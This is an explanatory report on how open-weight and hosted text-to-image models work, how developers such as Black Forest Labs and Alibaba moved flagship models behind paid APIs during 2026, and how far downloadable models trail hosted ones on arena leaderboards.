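# Open-weight and hosted image generation models: what happens to self-hosting when leading models move behind paid APIs

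## What are open-weight and hosted image models?

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written description. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them, set during training. Some developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone with enough hardware can then run these open-weight models. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and people can use the model only through a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send requests, usually for a price per image). Self-hosting means running a model on hardware that the user owns, or rents and controls.

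Both forms of release go back to 2022, when OpenAI offered DALL-E 2 as an online service and Stability AI and its academic partners published the weights of Stable Diffusion. Researchers, hobbyists and small firms have since built extensively on models with published weights. In 2026 some of the developers they relied on, including Alibaba and Black Forest Labs, offered their strongest models only as hosted services, while others, such as Ideogram and Krea, published weights.

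### From prompt to picture

Most leading systems are diffusion transformers trained with flow matching, according to *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026). A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over several steps until a picture remains. These systems use three separate networks, which are a text encoder, an image network and a decoder.

The download page *FLUX.2 Klein 4B, ONNX for the browser* includes the sample prompt "an old bookshop with a cat in the window". The model on that page, FLUX.2 klein 4B, is a small image generator from Black Forest Labs, a company founded by the creators of Stable Diffusion. ("4B" stands for four billion parameters, also called weights.) A text encoder, in this case the language model Qwen3, first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then turns each token into a long list of numbers that reflects the token's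 meaning in context. The image network receives only these lists.

The image network works on a latent, a compressed version of the picture, rather than on pixels. *ImageTTS* (2026) reports that in this family of models the latent has an eighth of the picture's height and width, with 32 numbers at each position. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels needs 786,432 colour values, while its latent holds 131,072 numbers, a sixth as many. At the start those numbers are random noise. A number called the seed determines the noise, so a user who repeats the same prompt, seed and settings on the same system can expect much the same picture.

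How the network knows what to remove comes from its training, which *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) sets out compactly. The trainer takes the latent of a real picture and mixes it with noise:

mixture = (1 − σ) × picture + σ × noise

The mixture is the clean picture when σ is 0 and pure noise when σ is 1. The network receives the mixture, σ and the encoded caption, and predicts the noise minus the picture, which gives the direction from picture to noise. Generation moves in the opposite direction, starting at σ = 1. Each step multiplies the network's prediction by a small step size, subtracts the result from the latent, and lowers σ by the step size, until σ reaches 0.

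The path between one picture and one sample of noise is a straight line, so a perfect prediction would allow a single step. But pure noise is compatible with countless bookshops and cats, so the network's best first guess is something like their average, which would look blurry. After a small step, the layout has begun to settle and fewer pictures remain possible, so the next prediction is sharper. Even so, straight paths allow fewer steps than earlier diffusion methods needed, according to *DiTailed* (2026). A guide from the University of Virginia (2026) gives the usual number as 20 to 50. The decoder then expands the finished latent into pixels in one pass.

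An autoregressive generator predicts visual tokens one at a time, each based on the ones before it, much as a language model writes a sentence. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes one such model, Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Image, in which the tokens come from a fixed list of 196,560 entries and a decoder turns the completed sequence into pixels.

### What each user gets

A self-hoster keeps the parts of an image generator as files on a disk. In ComfyUI, a free program for connecting those parts on screen, the guide to FLUX.2 klein 4B has the user download a text encoder, an image network and a decoder, put each in its own folder, and open a workflow file that connects them. People who prefer to write code can use Diffusers, a Python library from Hugging Face, which added support for Qwen-Image 2.1 and FLUX 3 Image Klein in October 2026, according to Releasebot's *diffusers Updates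 & Release Notes* (2026). File sizes vary widely. The browser version of klein 4B takes 6.5 GB and then works offline. The files of Qwen-Image, a 20-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen team, totalled 53.97 GB when Willison checked them for *Qwen-Image* (2025).

A user of a hosted model receives only the images and cannot inspect the model, alter it or keep a copy. The user's program sends a prompt, a few settings and a secret key that identifies the account. With Black Forest Labs' API, the program then checks a web address about every half second until the status changes to "Ready", and receives an image link that expires after ten minutes. Bria, another company that sells image generation, accepts a prompt, a style and a seed, and returns a link in the same way. By default, Bria's servers also run moderation checks on the prompt, any picture the user supplies and the result, and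 return an error if a check fails.

A model can be offered both as a download and through a hosted API. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced a model with 5.6 billion parameters that counts as open-weight because anyone can download it. The company also runs the model for customers, from $0.009 an image. The download includes two versions of the model, but the API offers only the faster one.

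### Degrees of access

Between full publication and a locked server lie several intermediate arrangements. In order of how much they let outsiders do, they are:

- Weights with training code and data. Zeng and colleagues, at Princeton University, released the 3-billion-parameter model i1 together with the code that trained it and the procedure that prepared its data, all of which came from public datasets.
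- Weights under a permissive licence, which allows commercial use, modification and redistribution with few conditions. FLUX.2 klein 4B has one of the commonest, Apache 2.0.
- Weights under a conditional licence, which allows commercial use within limits such as a ceiling on revenue. FLUX 3 Image Klein comes under one of these, the FLUX Kommunity License.
- Weights under a non-commercial licence. The larger sibling of klein 4B, FLUX.2 klein 9B, is free for non-commercial use, and businesses need a separate licence, as The Decoder reported.
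- API only. OpenAI's GPT Image models run on no hardware but the provider's, and OpenAI does not disclose even their number of parameters.
- Chat app only. GPT Image itself was briefly in this position: by the University of Virginia's dates it appeared in ChatGPT in March 2025 and in OpenAI's API in April. During that interval a person could ask for a picture, but a developer could not build a product on the model.

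People often call everything in the upper part of this list "open source", which confuses the licence with the materials released. The Virginia guide, for instance, describes an earlier Black Forest Labs model, FLUX.1 schnell, as fully open-source because of its Apache 2.0 licence. In software, the source is what programmers read and edit to make the program. The closest equivalent for a model is its training code and data, while the weights are more like the finished program. The comparison is imperfect, because people can usefully modify weights without seeing the data. But with the weights alone, they cannot rebuild the model, check which pictures it was trained on, or find out which training decision made it good.

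FLUX.2 dev, a model with 32 billion parameters, can be downloaded but is not open source. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry lists no data sources or training code, and a licence not approved by the Open Source Initiative, which certifies open-source licences. Users must also get through an access gate on Hugging Face before downloading the weights. A permissive licence would solve only part of the problem. Zeng and colleagues object that many leading developers publish weights without their training data or full recipe, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell which choices matter. They ran more than 300 controlled experiments, changing one choice at a time, and published everything needed to reproduce the resulting model, i1. They found that earlier models with this degree of openness had trailed the leading ones by a wide margin. "Open-weight" is a safer term than "open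 source" because it means only that the weights are available.

### Changing a model after its release

Having a model's weights matters largely because people can change them. The most direct way is fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights by continuing the model's training on new examples. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a very different task. *ImageTTS*, for example, retrains the base version of FLUX.2 klein 4B, an image generation model, to produce speech.

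Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, which is expensive and produces another file as large as the original. A LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation) avoids most of that expense and storage. Much of a network consists of matrices, which are large tables of numbers. LoRA training leaves each matrix W unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072, less than one per cent as many. The University of Virginia estimates that the resulting add-on typically takes up 10 to 100 MB. Users can share it, switch it off or swap it for another.

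Hobbyists mostly use LoRAs to teach a model a style or a character, but a LoRA can be trained on any part of the system. Many generators give better pictures when a separate language model first expands a short prompt into a detailed one. In *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, researchers trained a LoRA on the text encoder so that it would supply much of that detail itself, and left the image network and decoder unchanged. Users of an ordinary image API couldn't do this, because they can send prompts but can't access the encoder.

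Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits without changing the number of weights. FLUX 3 Image Klein has 5.6 billion weights in its image network. They fill 11.2 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each and 5.6 GB at 8 bits, which brings the model within reach of ordinary graphics cards. The browser version of klein 4B also depends on quantisation. Its text encoder occupies 8.05 GB in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-klein-4B* repository and 2.20 GB after conversion to 4 bits. The conversion loses some precision, though perhaps less than one would expect. The converted encoder's output has a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the original's, where 1 means that both point in exactly the same direction. This compares the encoders' numerical outputs, so it is weaker evidence about how the pictures look. Quantisation can also speed up generation. On one of its data-centre cards, NVIDIA (2026) measured text-to-image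 generation up to 1.62 times as fast with a 4-bit version of FLUX 3 Image Klein as with the 16-bit version.

Step distillation reduces the number of passes through the image network. A developer trains a second version of the model to reach in a few steps roughly the result that the first reaches in many. The distilled klein 4B needs four steps. On an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card, ComfyUI lists about 1.2 seconds for the distilled model, which is close to a live preview, and about 17 seconds for the undistilled base. Black Forest Labs releases both versions because the faster one gives up some variety. Its *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* page says the base produces more diverse output and recommends it for fine-tuning and LoRA training.

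### Local software, local models and rented servers

The word "local" often causes confusion because a program and the model it uses may be on different machines. ComfyUI runs on a home computer and can load weights from its disk. It can also send a prompt to a paid API, in which case only the software is local. On ComfyUI's page for FLUX.2 klein, the links for downloading the files are near a link to Comfy Cloud, which runs the same workflow on the company's servers.

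Some set-ups run part of the model locally and part on a remote server. FLUX.2 dev in its original form needs a data-centre graphics card. Black Forest Labs worked with Hugging Face on quantised versions for consumer hardware, and gives instructions for running one on an RTX 4090 with a remote text encoder. The user's computer generates the image, but every prompt first goes to someone else's machine, and the set-up stops working if that machine goes offline.

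A user can also run downloaded weights on a rented server. A cloud company owns the hardware and the prompts pass through its premises, but this is still self-hosting in the sense that the user chooses the model version, adds any LoRA, and decides when to change either. A third-party host, which is a company that serves another developer's model, bills in a similar way but gives the user much less control. NVIDIA offers klein 4B this way. The model is under Apache 2.0, but NVIDIA's *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b* page applies the company's own trial terms to the service. A customer who dislikes those terms can download the same weights and run them elsewhere, which is not possible with an API-only model.

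## Which leading models have closed, and which have opened?

In April 2022 OpenAI began giving people on a waiting list access to DALL-E 2, its hosted model. Stable Diffusion followed that August, and anyone with a good gaming computer could download it and generate pictures at home.

Most companies that began with hosted models have stayed with them. OpenAI went on to release DALL-E 3 and the GPT Image models, Google its Nano Banana models and ByteDance Seedream, all without publishing their flagship models' weights. Much of the leading group was therefore never open. Other companies have changed their policies. Stability AI, Black Forest Labs and Alibaba became popular with downloadable models and then began to hold some back. Ideogram, Krea, MiniMax and Nvidia published weights in 2026.

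### Stability AI

The first Stable Diffusion licence allowed commercial use, apart from a list of prohibited purposes, and the larger SDXL followed on similar terms in July 2023. But Stability AI offered Stable Diffusion 3 only through an API from April 2024 until June, when it published the weights of Medium, a version with 2 billion parameters, and kept the larger version hosted. Publishing the weights of smaller or weaker versions while keeping the flagship hosted is called tiered release.

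Stability AI kept its largest image model behind an API, but within about six months it published the weights of a successor of similar standing. Hobbyists had complained about Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's distorted human figures and about a licence that made businesses pay. In July 2024 the company changed the licence so that businesses with less than $1 million in annual revenue could use the model commercially for free. In October it published Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has about 8 billion parameters, on the same terms.

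By that time Stability AI had lost some of its leading researchers to a new competitor, and its position has since weakened. An undated company profile, Sacra's *Black Forest Labs*, still describes Stability AI as the incumbent among open-source developers, but bases this on SDXL, a 2023 model, and mentions financial constraints and turnover among investors. The profile is thin evidence, since it comes from a firm that writes for investors and gives no figures to support the description. The rivals that other developers name may be better evidence. When Black Forest Labs announced a downloadable model in October 2026, it named outside open-weight rivals from Alibaba and Krea, but none from Stability AI.

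### Black Forest Labs

Black Forest Labs launched in August 2024 with a family of models called FLUX.1 and $31 million in seed funding, according to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). FLUX.1 came in three versions, which *Out of the Black Forest*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes:

- FLUX.1 pro was available only through an API, at roughly $0.055 an image. The company did not disclose its size.
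- FLUX.1 dev had 12 billion parameters and downloadable weights, under a non-commercial licence. Black Forest Labs made it by distilling pro, which means training it to imitate the hosted model.
- FLUX.1 schnell (German for "fast") also had 12 billion parameters. Its weights were under Apache 2.0, so businesses could use it freely.

Black Forest Labs kept its strongest model hosted from its first day, despite its reputation as an open company that later closed. In 2024, it released a closely related downloadable model on the same day as the strongest one. It later added specialised downloadable versions, including FLUX.1 Fill dev, which repaints part of a picture, and FLUX.1 Kontext dev, which edits pictures from written instructions. VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX 3 capable of generating images* notes that Kontext dev was for research and non-commercial use, although its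 licence let people use the resulting images commercially.

FLUX.2 followed the same plan in November 2025. The pro and flex versions were hosted, while the 32-billion-parameter dev version had public weights. AlternativeTo's *Black Forest Labs releases Flux 2 image models with open weights* (2025) reported support for images of up to four megapixels and up to ten reference images per request. The dev model was more than two and a half times as large as its predecessor, too large to run unmodified on home computers, but several companies soon offered to host it. Particle.news' *Black Forest Labs Debuts FLUX.2, Advanced Image Models With Open Weights* lists Replicate, Together AI, Cloudflare and four more. Cloudflare accepted four reference images of 512 by 512 pixels, fewer than the ten that Black Forest Labs advertised.

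The much smaller klein models came out in January 2026, and only klein 4B had a permissive licence. At that point, a small business could still build a product on the latest generation of FLUX without paying or asking permission, but only if it used the smallest model.

Black Forest Labs departed from its usual release pattern with FLUX 3, a single model for images, video and sound, which it announced on 23 July 2026. The model launched without downloadable weights or a public API. The company chose early users of the video and robotics versions from those who applied, and planned to release the image version within weeks. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) gives feedback, a smooth rollout and safety testing as reasons for the staged release. The company also promised an open-weight version, FLUX 3 Dev, for later in the year. VentureBeat pointed out that this came last in the planned sequence,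 whereas developers were used to receiving a downloadable FLUX model with a major launch or soon after it. Earlier dev models handled only images, but FLUX 3 Dev was also to cover video, audio and the prediction of robot actions.

On 15 October 2026, twelve weeks after the announcement, Black Forest Labs published the weights of a narrower model, FLUX 3 Image Klein, which generates and edits images but does not handle video or sound. It shares several abilities with the full FLUX 3 Image model, including 4K output and boxes that control where an object goes. The company reserved little for paying customers, though it says its own API also expands prompts automatically and restores the unedited parts of a picture exactly.

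Seven weeks later, on 3 December, Black Forest Labs launched FLUX 3.1 Image. *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) begins with links to a free trial, the API and its documentation, whereas the Klein announcement began with a link to the weights. AlternativeTo's *FLUX 3.1 Image adds 3-second generation and mask editing* (2026) lists two ways to use the model, the API and the company's Image Studio website. A one-megapixel image costs $0.015 in the fast mode and $0.030 in the quality mode.

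The public can use FLUX 3.1 Image only as a hosted model, but large customers may be able to run it themselves. Black Forest Labs says companies can license "FLUX weights", fine-tune them with help from its engineers, and run the result on their own infrastructure. This seems to include the 3.1 weights, though the company doesn't explicitly say so. If so, self-hosting the newest FLUX model requires negotiating a license, which is little use to a hobbyist or a university student, and perhaps not much to a small firm.

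Each generation of the company's models has had a hosted flagship and at least one downloadable version, so the change in 2026 is smaller than a move from open to closed. But the wait for the downloadable model grew from nothing to twelve weeks, and the model released was small. FLUX 3 Image Klein has a conditional licence, which is more restrictive than the licences for schnell and klein 4B, which any business could use, but less restrictive than those for the dev models, which no business could use without a separate agreement.

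### Alibaba

Alibaba's case is closer to a real closure, because its first flagship image model was fully downloadable. The Qwen team announced Qwen-Image and published its weights on 4 August 2025, according to its release log. The licence was Apache 2.0. ComfyUI supported the model a day later. The team released an editing version on 18 August and an improved one on 22 September, which it described as a monthly iteration.

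That same September, Alibaba stopped publishing the weights of its best video models. Wan 2.1 and Wan 2.2 had been downloadable under Apache 2.0, and many hobbyists ran them at home. Wan 2.5 and its successors were available only as hosted services. Alibaba's video generator HappyHorse 1.1 also had closed weights, according to VentureBeat's July 2026 comparison. The company evidently decided product by product, since it kept publishing weights for image models through the rest of 2025, including Qwen-Image-Layered, which separates a picture into layers, and Qwen-Image-2512, dated December 2025.

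Access to Qwen's image models changed with Qwen-Image-2.0 in February 2026. The model did both generation and editing with 7 billion parameters, about a third as many as the original, so it should have been much easier to run at home. But developers could use it only through an invitation-only API test on Alibaba Cloud, and everyone else only through a free demonstration in the Qwen Chat app.

In its report on the launch, The Decoder said open weights were likely to follow. It cited LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, where most users expected Alibaba to repeat what it had done with the first Qwen-Image. According to the article, Alibaba had released that model's weights under Apache 2.0 about a month after launch. According to the Qwen team's log, however, it released them at launch in 2025. The absence of weights on launch day this time was therefore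 already a departure from the precedent and a reason to doubt the forecast.

The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhao et al., May 2026) described the model, but its weights were not released. On the paper's Hugging Face page, one reader asked whether the model would ever be open source, and another put the probability at 50/50. The second reader had noticed that a published report did not indicate whether Alibaba would release a model's weights. Its language model Qwen 3.5 had public weights but no report, while Qwen 3.5 Omni, which also handles sound and images, had a report but no public weights.

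Qwen-Image-3.0 followed in July 2026, also as a hosted model. Alibaba then published weights for another model, Qwen-Image-2.1, on 20 September. TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026) reported this as an open-source release and did not mention the licence. Cornelißen (2026), in *Modell-News*, focused on the licence and found that the four earlier downloadable models (Qwen-Image, Qwen-Image-Edit, Layered and 2512) were all under Apache 2.0. Version 2.1 came under a research licence that forbids commercial use. A business that wants to use it must write to an Alibaba laboratory in Hangzhou to ask for a separate agreement.

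Versions 2.0 and 2.1 both have an image network of 7 billion parameters, combine generation with editing and produce 2K pictures. The name 2.1 also suggests a revision of the same model, though these similarities don't prove it. If so, the people who had waited for 2.0 received something very like it, or slightly better, but after seven months instead of one, and only once Alibaba had a newer model to sell. The forum's forecast therefore came true late for students and hobbyists, but it was wrong for businesses, because 2.1 lacks the Apache licence that had made the earlier models usable in a product.

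Alibaba and Black Forest Labs both release some models publicly and keep others hosted, but they divide them differently. Black Forest Labs divides its models mainly by size, so the small model of the current generation is public and the large one is hosted. In 2026 Alibaba divided its models by age, keeping version 3.0 on its servers and offering a 2-series model for download. Alibaba's public model can be as large as an earlier flagship, but it is already behind the hosted model when it is released.

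Neither company has withdrawn any model it had already released. The Apache licence cannot be revoked for copies that people already have. Cornelißen expects the older Qwen models to remain the practical choice for many teams, even though they are weaker. A business that built on Qwen-Image in 2025 still has a working model but can no longer expect free improvements.

### Ideogram, Krea, MiniMax and Nvidia

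While Alibaba was withholding the weights of its flagship models, other companies began releasing theirs. Ideogram, a Canadian company known for images with legible lettering, had offered its generators only as a hosted service since 2023, but in 2026 it published the weights of Ideogram 4.0. This is the clearest reversal among image developers, because Ideogram already had paying customers for a closed product and no tradition of open releases.

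Ideogram has not opened every model it has made since version 4.0. In its October 2026 comparison, Black Forest Labs listed Ideogram V4.5 among the closed models. Developers who adopted version 4.0 hoping for regular upgrades are therefore in much the same position as those who adopted Qwen-Image, because they still have the weights but the next version is hosted.

Krea runs a design application that offers image models from many companies, and it was one of the firms that tested FLUX 3 before its general release, according to VentureBeat. Within a few months of that testing, it also published weights for its own model, Krea 2, which competes with Black Forest Labs' open-weight models. Black Forest Labs counts 12.9 billion parameters in Krea 2's image network, more than twice as many as in FLUX 3 Image Klein's. Unlike Klein, Krea 2 can't edit existing pictures. Krea also sells hosted access,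 in Medium and Large tiers.

MiniMax, a Chinese company which had offered its Hailuo video generators as hosted services, published weights for its image model H3-Image. Nvidia did the same with its autoregressive image generator, Nemotron-Labs-Image. Unlike most model developers, Nvidia earns its money from the chips that models run on, so it has little to lose if people download an image generator instead of paying for a hosted one.

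The Decoder mentions two other Chinese releases from the months before Qwen-Image-2.0. Meituan, best known for food delivery, released the 6-billion-parameter LongCat-Image in December 2025, and Zhipu AI released the 16-billion-parameter GLM-Image under the permissive MIT licence in January 2026. New suppliers of downloadable image models appeared about as fast as older ones, such as Alibaba and Black Forest Labs, became more careful, so the overall supply was not drying up in 2026. But recent, strong models that any business could use without conditions became scarcer, because the licences on the new releases were often restrictive.

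The table gives the main releases in order of date. "Hosted" means that the developer published no weights for that model.

| Model | Date | Access | Licence type |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | Hosted | None |
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | Weights | Commercial use, with prohibited purposes |
| SDXL | July 2023 | Weights | Commercial use, with prohibited purposes |
| FLUX.1 pro | August 2024 | Hosted | None |
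| FLUX.1 dev | August 2024 | Weights | Non-commercial |
| FLUX.1 schnell | August 2024 | Weights | Permissive |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | October 2024 | Weights | Conditional |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | Weights | Permissive |
| Wan 2.5 (video) | September 2025 | Hosted | None |
| FLUX.2 pro and flex | November 2025 | Hosted | None |
| FLUX.2 dev | November 2025 | Weights | Non-commercial |
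| FLUX.2 klein 4B | January 2026 | Weights | Permissive |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B | January 2026 | Weights | Non-commercial |
| GLM-Image | January 2026 | Weights | Permissive |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | February 2026 | Hosted | None |
| Qwen-Image-3.0 | July 2026 | Hosted | None |
| FLUX 3 | July 2026 | Hosted, early access | None |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | September 2026 | Weights | Non-commercial |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | October 2026 | Weights | Conditional |
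| FLUX 3.1 Image | December 2026 | Hosted | Private licences for companies |
| Ideogram 4.0, Krea 2, H3-Image, Nemotron-Labs-Image | During 2026 | Weights | Often restrictive |

### Language models

Language models are a useful comparison because some of the same companies make them and the debate over publishing weights has gone on longer there. Alibaba's record is again the most eventful. In April 2025 it published the Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, the largest with 235 billion parameters. In September, the same month as Wan 2.5, it released the larger Qwen3-Max only as a hosted model. In 2026 it reversed itself and released the weights of the largest Qwen3.8 model. On 16 November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max, which is available only through Alibaba's API and apps.

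*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the new model with earlier Qwen flagships, which it describes as open-weight. That is true of Qwen3.8, but Qwen3-Max was available only as a hosted model. In about fourteen months, Alibaba has gone from hosting its top language model to publishing its weights and back to hosting, so Qwen4-Max does not mark the end of a long policy of openness. This history is a reason for caution in predicting the next release from the last one, and the same caution seems sensible for Qwen-Image.

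Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, have let the public download models that were their flagships at the time, instead of following the tiered pattern. DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025 and V3.2 on the same terms that December, and it also sold access to both through its own API. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a modified MIT licence, which requires only very large commercial users to display the model's name.

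OpenAI's practice looks more like that of Black Forest Labs. In August 2025 it published two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under Apache 2.0. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, and it kept its stronger GPT models hosted. It has not released a comparable open-weight image model alongside its hosted GPT Image models.

Meta has changed its position the most. It was the best-known American advocate of open weights, and published its Llama models, up to Llama 4 in April 2025, under its own licence with limits for very large companies. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced. Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, as a hosted model in April 2026.

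Some newer releases fall between these policies. StepFun, another Chinese developer, opened the API for its language model Step 5 Preview on 20 September 2026 and promised the weights for 15 October. On the day of the announcement, Cornelißen found a Hugging Face repository containing only a configuration file, with no weights, licence or description. Black Forest Labs also planned to serve paying customers first with FLUX 3, but it promised a separate open version "later this year", whereas StepFun gave a date and said it would publish the model it was selling. Four days before StepFun's announcement, China Telecom released Xing4.0, a language model with 29 billion parameters, with its weights and an Apache 2.0 licence. Cornelißen considered it the most useful of that week's releases for people building products and noted that it had attracted the least attention.

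The image and language fields are therefore most alike among companies that sell access to a flagship and also want outside developers to build on their work. Black Forest Labs and OpenAI both publish smaller models for that purpose. Alibaba's flagships in both fields were closed at the end of 2026. But language model developers near the front, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, have repeatedly published their best model under terms that nearly any business can accept. No image developer of comparable standing has done so for several generations. Alibaba came closest, with a series of Apache-licensed models from August to December 2025.

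A model's size also affects who loses when it closes. Qwen4-Max is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.4 trillion parameters. It uses only some of them for each request, but a server still has to keep them all available. Even at 4 bits each, they would fill 1.2 terabytes, as much as the combined memory of about 38 RTX 5090 cards. If Alibaba had published the weights, almost nobody could have run them at home. The immediate gain would have gone to cloud companies, which could have competed to serve the model, and to their customers, who could have switched between providers.

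Qwen-Image-2.0 has 7 billion parameters, which would take up about 7 GB at 8 bits each. A text encoder adds to that, but the whole system would probably fit on hardware that many hobbyists already own. By keeping the model on its servers, Alibaba withheld something that individuals could have used without a cloud company.

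## How far behind are downloadable models, and how do they catch up?

When a model like Qwen-Image-2.0 isn't released for download, how much self-hosters lose depends on how good the downloadable models are. In late September 2026, the best downloadable model had reached a level that hosted models first reached about ten months earlier. In blind comparisons, people would probably prefer OpenAI's newest model to it a little over 70% of the time. Both estimates are based on votes about single pictures. The gap is much smaller for some kinds of work and much larger for others.

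### From blind votes to a win rate

In an arena, a website shows a visitor two pictures that different models generated from the same prompt, hides the models' names, and asks which picture is better. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs one of these arenas. Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena* put the number of votes at more than 45,000 when it opened. The firm turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system that chess players have long used. The difference between two ratings gives the share of votes that one model should win against the other:

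expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The gap is the model's rating minus its opponent's. Equal ratings give a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or about 91%. The ratings are the numbers that make these predictions fit the recorded votes as closely as possible. Adding 100 points to every model would change no prediction, so the scale needs a fixed point. In September 2026 that point was FLUX.2 dev, at 1000.

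On 29 September, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* with a rating of 1195. The best open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, ranked eighteenth at 1035. Under the standard Elo formula, that 160-point gap gives the OpenAI model an expected win rate of 71.5% in head-to-head comparisons. Each rating has a 95% confidence interval of about ten points either way, so the expected win rate would be 69% or 74% if both ratings were off by that much in opposite directions.

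This percentage measures how often people prefer a picture, not how much better it is. A slight advantage that nearly everyone notices can produce the same win rate as a large one that some voters don't care about. The loss also depends on which hosted model a person would otherwise pay for. Qwen-Image-2.1 was only 53 points behind Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, Alibaba's own hosted flagship, so it should win 42% of votes against that model.

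MiniMax released H3-Image on 11 November. A day later, 爱范儿's *MiniMax H3-Image 发布后，登顶AA文生图、图像编辑开放权重双榜* (2026) reported that the model ranked first among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's leaderboards for image generation and editing. The best downloadable model had therefore improved within two months, but that ranking doesn't show how far it was from the hosted ones.

Combining tables from different dates would misstate that distance. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* rated GPT Image 2 at 1339 on 21 June 2026 and at 1171 in September. In the September table, GPT Image 2 leads Qwen-Image-2.1 by 136 points, a win rate of 69%. Using its June rating instead would increase the gap to 304 points and the win rate to 85%.

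Subtracting a constant from the scores in the older table would not correct the error, because the models' scores changed by different amounts. Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super, in a version with added planning software, was the best open-weight model in June. It lost 237 points by September, while GPT Image 2 lost 168. GPT Image 2's expected win rate against Cosmos3-Super rose from 65% to 74%, although both entries kept the same names. New prompts, different voters, new opponents or a change in the calculation could each have contributed.

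Rankings also differ between arenas. Pandaily's *Tencent Hunyuan Image 3.0* (2025) reported that this open-weight model from Tencent, the Chinese technology company, ranked first in preliminary results on LMArena, a rival to Artificial Analysis's board, ahead of Google's Nano Banana. In Artificial Analysis's September 2026 table, the downloadable HunyuanImage 3.0 is 42 points behind Nano Banana. Rankings of hosted models differ too. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) announced in August that the model ranked second on LMArena, by then called Arena. Artificial Analysis ranked it fifth in September, though two of the four models above it were new that month.

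IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports the rival board's figures for the last week of November. ByteDance's hosted Seedream 5.5 entered in eleventh place at 1296, the highest position of any Chinese model, so every Chinese open-weight model on the board ranked below eleventh. New models join only after collecting enough votes, so H3-Image may not have been on the board yet.

### The gap in months

The gap is easier to picture as a delay than as a difference in ratings. For each model that became the best open-weight model, the delay is the number of months between its release and that of the earliest hosted model in the September table with an equal or higher rating. The table includes eight such open-weight models, but too few hosted models from before late 2023 to go further back.

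| New open-weight leader | Released | Rating | Earliest hosted model rated as high | Released | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | February 2024 | 776 | DALL-E 3 | September 2023 | 5 |
| FLUX.1 dev | August 2024 | 841 | Midjourney v6 | December 2023 | 8 |
| Infinity 8B | February 2025 | 874 | Midjourney v6 | December 2023 | 14 |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 888 | FLUX.1 pro | August 2024 | 12 |
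| HunyuanImage 3.0 | September 2025 | 944 | Seedream 3.0 and GPT Image 1 | April 2025 | 5 |
| FLUX.2 dev | November 2025 | 1000 | GPT Image 1 | April 2025 | 7 |
| Ideogram 4.0 (Quality) | June 2026 | 1011 | Seedream 4.0 | September 2025 | 9 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | September 2026 | 1035 | Nano Banana Pro | November 2025 | 10 |

The lag varies too much across these eight cases to establish a trend in either direction. It doubles in a year over the last four rows, which on their own look like a steady decline for open weights. But it had already risen from 5 months to 14 by early 2025, then fallen back to 5 when Tencent released one strong model. Counting from Infinity 8B, a ByteDance model, would suggest that the gap had shrunk.

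Some of the lags also depend on rating differences that voters could hardly detect. Ideogram 4.0 is one point ahead of GPT Image 1, and each rating is uncertain by more than that. If the two count as equal, Ideogram's lag is 14 months instead of 9. Infinity 8B has the same rating as Midjourney v6, but with one more point its earliest match would be a hosted model from August 2024, and its lag would fall from 14 months to 6. The lags for HunyuanImage 3.0 and FLUX.2 dev are more robust, because no hosted model from before April 2025 has a rating close to either.

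Large jumps by hosted models also mean that open-weight models can improve without reducing their lag. Nano Banana Pro entered 72 points above Seedream 4.0, the best hosted model until then. Any open-weight model rated between the two is matched to Nano Banana Pro, so each month that passes before its release adds a month to its lag. H3-Image, released in November 2026, would have a lag of twelve months on the September scale unless it rated above 1100, which would mean beating Qwen-Image-2.1 in about 59% of votes.

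Ratings for models labeled "open weights" may not all apply to the downloadable files. HunyuanImage 3.0 appears twice in the September table, at 944 for the downloadable model and at 985 for the version that Tencent runs on its own cloud. By the formula, voters should prefer the cloud version 56% of the time. Tencent may have used better settings or rewritten users' prompts before generating. The lag stays at five months with either rating, because GPT Image 1 is rated above both. Most other open-weight models have one entry with an API price beside it, including Ideogram 4.0 (Quality) at $100 per thousand images. If a developer's API does extra work on the prompt, that entry may overstate how well the files perform on their own.

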